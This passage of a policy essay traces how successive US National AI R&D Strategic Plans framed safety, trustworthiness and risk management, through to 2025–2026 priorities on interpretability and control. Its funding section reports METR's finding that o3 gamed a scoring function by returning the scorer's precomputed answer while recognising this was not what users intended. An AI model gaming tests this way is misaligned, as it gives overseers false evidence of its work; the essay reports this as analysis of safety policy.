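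The 2016 subsection on long-term safety and the 2023 paragraph are both about 90 words long, so a lack of space does not explain why the 2023 text lists risks where the 2016 text listed research tasks. The change raised the standing of the concern in an official document, but it weakened a plan whose purpose is to direct research.

### Funding and specification gaming since 2023

The clearest federal investment close to the 2016 agenda is the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It opened in early 2023, while the 2019 text was still in force, so the 2023 paragraph can't have prompted it. The foundation offered $20 million over two rounds, part of it from the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and announced awards of $10.9 million in October 2023. The programme is closer to self-monitoring than to value learning, since it asked for rigorous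 evidence that learning systems are safe, including ways to watch for unexpected behaviour after release and to inspect a model's internal logic.

The sum, roughly $10 million a year, was less than 1% of what the government had spent on AI research in 2015, and federal spending had grown since then. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and the foundation does not appear to have opened another round.

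Specification gaming has become a practical problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one task, which asked for faster code, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it as its own. The rate was under 1% on a broader set of tasks. METR noted that o3 could read the whole scoring function in the first set, which probably made cheating easier.

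METR also asked o3 whether such solutions matched what the user had intended, and it answered that they did not. This is a problem for the 2016 agenda, which defined value learning as inferring what users want, because the model could already do that in these cases and still gamed the score.

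## How "trustworthy AI" and risk management became the organising terms

In the executive summary of each edition, the drafters listed the qualities that AI systems should have under Strategy 4:

| Edition | Qualities, in order |
|---|---|
| 2016 | reliable, dependable, trustworthy |
| 2019 | reliable, dependable, safe, trustworthy |
| 2023 | trustworthy, reliable, dependable, safe |

"Trustworthy" moved from last to first in the list of adjectives. This is only slight evidence of a shift, since a writer might reorder adjectives for sound, but the word's role in the rest of the plan also changed. In 2016 it described one quality of a finished system, and a short subsection of Strategy 4 discussed how users come to trust such a system. By 2023 "trustworthy AI" was an umbrella term for AI with a set of desired properties, including safety, privacy and fairness, and the National Science and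 Technology Council named American leadership in trustworthy AI as an aim of the entire plan.

The National Science and Technology Council began its 2016 summary with the condition that, before AI systems come into widespread use, people need assurance that they will operate in a "controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner". In the 2019 summary, the Council replaced this condition with a call to "advance knowledge of how to design" such systems, and it kept the new wording in 2023. The condition remained in the body of the 2019 plan only because the drafters reprinted Strategy 4 from 2016.

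### Trust as a user's attitude

The 2016 subsection, "Building trust", gives work to two groups. Designers have to make accurate, reliable systems with informative interfaces, and operators have to take the time to learn how a system works and where its limits are. The drafters looked for a model in complex systems that people already trust, such as the manual controls of a vehicle, and found that these tend to have five properties:

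- transparent: the user can see how the system operates
- credible: the user accepts its outputs
- auditable: people can evaluate it
- reliable: it acts as the user intended
- recoverable: the user can take back control

A steering wheel does well on all five, but the program that looks for cancer in lymph nodes does not, because a pathologist can't see how it reaches a result. She can still audit it by checking its answers against her own, and recover control by ignoring it.

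Unlike the other terms, credibility describes the user's state of mind. A program with a polished display might be credible but wrong. This can easily happen, as in the chess experiment described earlier, where explanations pleased people whether or not they were correct. Asking for accuracy and training as well gave the drafters some protection, but they did not distinguish between a system that people trust and one that deserves trust.

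### The 2019 heading

The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 plan kept "Building trust" and added new text above it, headed "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems". The new text was more concerned with whether trust is justified. It warned that as systems grow more complex, their decisions may become harder to explain in ways that "justify high levels of trust from human users". It also suggested borrowing from safety engineers in other fields, who have learned to allow for misbehaviour by autonomous machines that don't use AI.

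Part of the push came from outside the government. The request for comments in September 2018 drew nearly 50 responses, which, according to the executive summary, called for "greater attention to making AI trustworthy". A box in the introduction gives trustworthiness less prominence, listing it as one of several common themes, along with datasets, the workforce and partnerships with industry. It also reports that many respondents endorsed the 2016 plan as it stood, and that a significant number wanted more work on applications such as medical imaging and manufacturing.

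The respondents used "trustworthiness" to cover fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The new text in Strategy 4 adopted their word in its heading but had a narrower scope. It dealt mostly with attacks, testing and containment, and the drafters left fairness and ethics largely to Strategy 3.

Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed four months before the update appeared, pushed in the same direction. It told agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets, sought American leadership in technical standards for AI, and directed NIST to plan the government's part in developing standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy systems. A standard needs properties that a tester can check, and a user's attitude is hard to check. The order also gave an economic reason for caring about trust, stating that the country "must foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies"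 to realise their full potential.

The 2019 update contains an early example of the approach that NIST later generalised. In October 2018 the Department of Transportation issued guidance on automated vehicles, and by May 2019 fourteen companies had published voluntary self-assessments of how they would build safety into the design and testing of their driving systems.

"Trustworthy" was well established in federal policy before the Biden administration. In December 2020 Trump signed "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government", an order that still appears on the White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. A month later the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which requires the government to maintain an AI R&D plan, made leadership in trustworthy AI one of the initiative's purposes. It also required NIST to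 write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The 2023 plan followed this law in adopting the term throughout.

### Risk comes first in 2023

The 2016 and 2019 plans open with the benefits of AI. In the 2023 update, the National Science and Technology Council opens by arguing that to seize AI's opportunities, the nation "must first work to manage its risks".

The word "trustworthy" comes first in the summary of Strategy 4 but does not occur in the two pages that follow, where the subheadings refer to safety and security. "Trust" appears in a subheading of Strategy 2, on how people work with AI, which suits the 2016 plan's sense of trust as a user's attitude. "Trustworthy AI" has a subheading in Strategy 9, on international cooperation. The term had become a general description of the government's aims, and Strategy 4 covered two of its components, safety and security.

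The 2023 plan defines both safety and security, unlike the earlier editions. Following a workshop report on AI trustworthiness, it defines safety as "mitigating against a system producing new harm". Security means monitoring whether a system keeps its integrity, meaning that it remains unaltered.

Under this definition, safety is an activity with no fixed end point. This suits risk management, in which people reduce a danger as far as seems worthwhile and accept what remains. It fits less well with the demand in the 2019 plan for proof that a system does what it should and nothing more.

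It is also unclear what counts as new. If the lymph-node program replaced a more accurate pathologist, patients would plainly suffer new harm. If it replaced less accurate software, it would make fewer errors in total but might miss some tumours the old software caught. The definition doesn't settle whether that is a safety problem.

The strategy's definition of security is too narrow for its own research agenda. The strategy calls for research on defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data without altering the program, so monitoring the program's integrity would not reveal the attack.

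### The NIST framework

The 2023 plan describes its use of "safety" and "security" as consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and names the framework as a guide for Strategy 6, on standards and benchmarks. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on the framework, was also on the plan's writing team and co-chaired the subcommittee on machine learning and AI.

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It divides the work of managing risk into four functions, which a hospital could apply to the lymph-node program as follows:

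- Govern: decide who answers for the program, what the hospital's policies are and who may switch the program off. This function runs through the other three.
- Map: describe where and how staff will use the program, and who might be harmed if it fails.
- Measure: test the program and track its errors, including any differences between groups of patients.
- Manage: rank the risks, spend money and staff time on the worst, and prepare a response for when something goes wrong.

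The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST regards validity and reliability as the foundation for the rest, since a private and well-explained system is of little use if its answers are wrong.

This list adds privacy, fairness and security to the five properties of 2016 and drops credibility. Dropping credibility is an improvement, because a developer can no longer score well merely by persuading people.

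Reliability is on both lists but has a different meaning. In 2016 a reliable system was one that "acts as the user intended". Under NIST's engineering definition, a reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The robot vacuum that dumps its dirt and collects it again meets its stated requirement every day without breaking down, so it is reliable in NIST's sense. It isn't reliable in the 2016 sense, because its owner intended it to keep the floor clean.

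NIST's requirement of validity closes part of this gap. A system is valid if there is evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use, so a manufacturer who wrote down "keeps floors clean" would soon find that the vacuum fails. But someone has to write the right requirement first, which people often can't do. The 2016 plan proposed research on value learning for that reason, and the 2023 plan no longer included it.

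### What the vocabulary gains and loses

Dividing trustworthiness into parts is useful mainly because people can measure many of them. No test directly shows whether a program is trustworthy, but a laboratory can count the tumours it misses, compare its error rates for men and women, and try to extract patient records from it. Hospitals that use the same definitions can compare results. The National Science and Technology Council hoped that investment in standards and research would help people "calibrate trust" in deployed systems, meaning rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. This is a better goal than increasing trust, since a pathologist who trusts a poor program too much is worse off than one who ignores it.

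A shared term also helps an administration instruct many agencies at once. According to Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023), a White House memorandum of August 2023 put trustworthy AI first among the research priorities for fiscal year 2025. The White House asked agencies to fund work to counter threats to safety, security, democracy, privacy, civil rights and economic opportunity. This list was broad enough that a health agency and a defence agency could both find work that fitted their missions.

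That breadth disadvantages safety research, because an agency could follow the memorandum faithfully by studying privacy and never fund a project on systems that pursue the wrong goals. None of NIST's seven characteristics is about goals as such, so checking the agency's research against them would not reveal the omission.

Risk management also works best on dangers that people can estimate. If a fault has a 2% chance each year of delaying 50 diagnoses, the hospital can compare the expected average of one delayed diagnosis a year with the price of a repair. Nobody can make the same calculation for the existential risk that the 2023 plan names, so a manager who ranks risks and has a limited budget may put it last.

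In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST cautions that a risk that cannot be measured is not necessarily low. It also advises that if a system presents catastrophic risks, developers should stop work on it safely until they can manage those risks. But the framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so developers can judge for themselves whether the advice applies.

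The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's question about alignment, "to whom?", is just as hard to answer for trustworthiness. A hospital might reasonably trust a program that saves money and rarely errs, but patients in a group for whom it errs more often should not. NIST's inclusion of fairness in trustworthiness at least makes someone check whether a program errs more often for some groups than others.

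Some critics objected to including social aims at all. In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, the second Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, citing free speech. The instruction did not change the four functions, and elsewhere the administration blamed slow adoption of AI partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk. Biden's officials had argued nearly the same in Strategy 4, warning that uncertainty about safety would hold back adoption. The dispute was over which risks belong in the framework, but it also shows that when safety research shares an umbrella term with contested causes, a change of government puts the term in doubt.

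### The wording since 2023

The label "trustworthy AI" disappeared in April 2025, when the government asked the public how to rewrite the plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated the aim of making the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. It listed about a dozen examples of research that federal agencies might prioritise, from new kinds of hardware to AI for national security. One was "research into AI standards, security and reliability", and another mentioned robustness in changing environments. The list did not mention trustworthiness, alignment or safety.

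This is easy to overinterpret, because the foundation described the examples as incomplete and added that many other areas could be relevant. The request also kept security, reliability and robustness, which earlier drafters had treated as components of trustworthiness, although it dropped the term itself. Although the request referred to the existing text as the previous administration's plan, the heading about trustworthy AI came from Trump's first term.

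NITRD published 333 responses, about seven times as many as in 2018. Officials promised to consider comments people had already sent about the Action Plan.

The *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, is more specific about safety research than the request had been. In it, the administration assigned two priorities to the next edition of the R&D strategic plan: research that might lead to entirely new approaches to AI, and "fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness".

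The reasoning behind the second priority is close to that of the 2016 plan. The administration noted that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. The 2016 plan raised the case of a doctor who must justify a diagnosis, but the main concern was now the use of AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. ARI, an advocacy group, welcomed the passage and treated it as central to the Action Plan.

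The term "control" might bring back some of what the 2023 drafters removed. Safety researchers use it for measures that keep a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong, such as monitoring its actions and restricting its access to other computers. These measures are related to the self-monitoring and confinement in the 2016 agenda. However, the administration didn't define the word, and it could also mean keeping a military system responsive to its operators. None of the three terms corresponds to value learning.

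In addition to the next edition, the administration called for a DARPA programme on the same three subjects, to be run with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also called for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things.

Kratsios and Vought (2026), the heads of the White House science and budget offices, set out research priorities for fiscal year 2028 in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*. They treated AI mainly as an instrument for other sciences, whereas the equivalent memorandum three years earlier had put trustworthy AI at the top. The 2026 memorandum's chief project is the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought wanted to avoid crowding areas of AI research where private money is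 plentiful, and told agencies to favour work that companies are unlikely to do. Safety research could qualify under that rule, as it did in 2016, but an agency would have to make the case itself.

The three terms from the Action Plan reappeared in August 2026 in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). Readers could mistake this document for the new edition because it also comes from OSTP, but it answers a requirement in the CHIPS and Science Act and supports the president's National Security Strategy. It covers submarines, space and biotechnology as well as AI. The strategy says that approaching artificial general intelligence "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats", though its response is for the United States to lead in the technology. An appendix lists twelve subfields of AI that matter for national security, including interpretability,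 control and adversarial robustness, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026).

The Next Web also referred to an AI plan that OSTP "still owes", a more detailed strategy that OSTP and the National Security Council are due to coordinate as a follow-up to the August document. That strategy is separate from the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. There is still no sign of the R&D plan's next edition. NITRD describes it in the future tense on its public comments page, and none of the executive orders and fact sheets on the White House's AI website, which run to June 2026, announces it.
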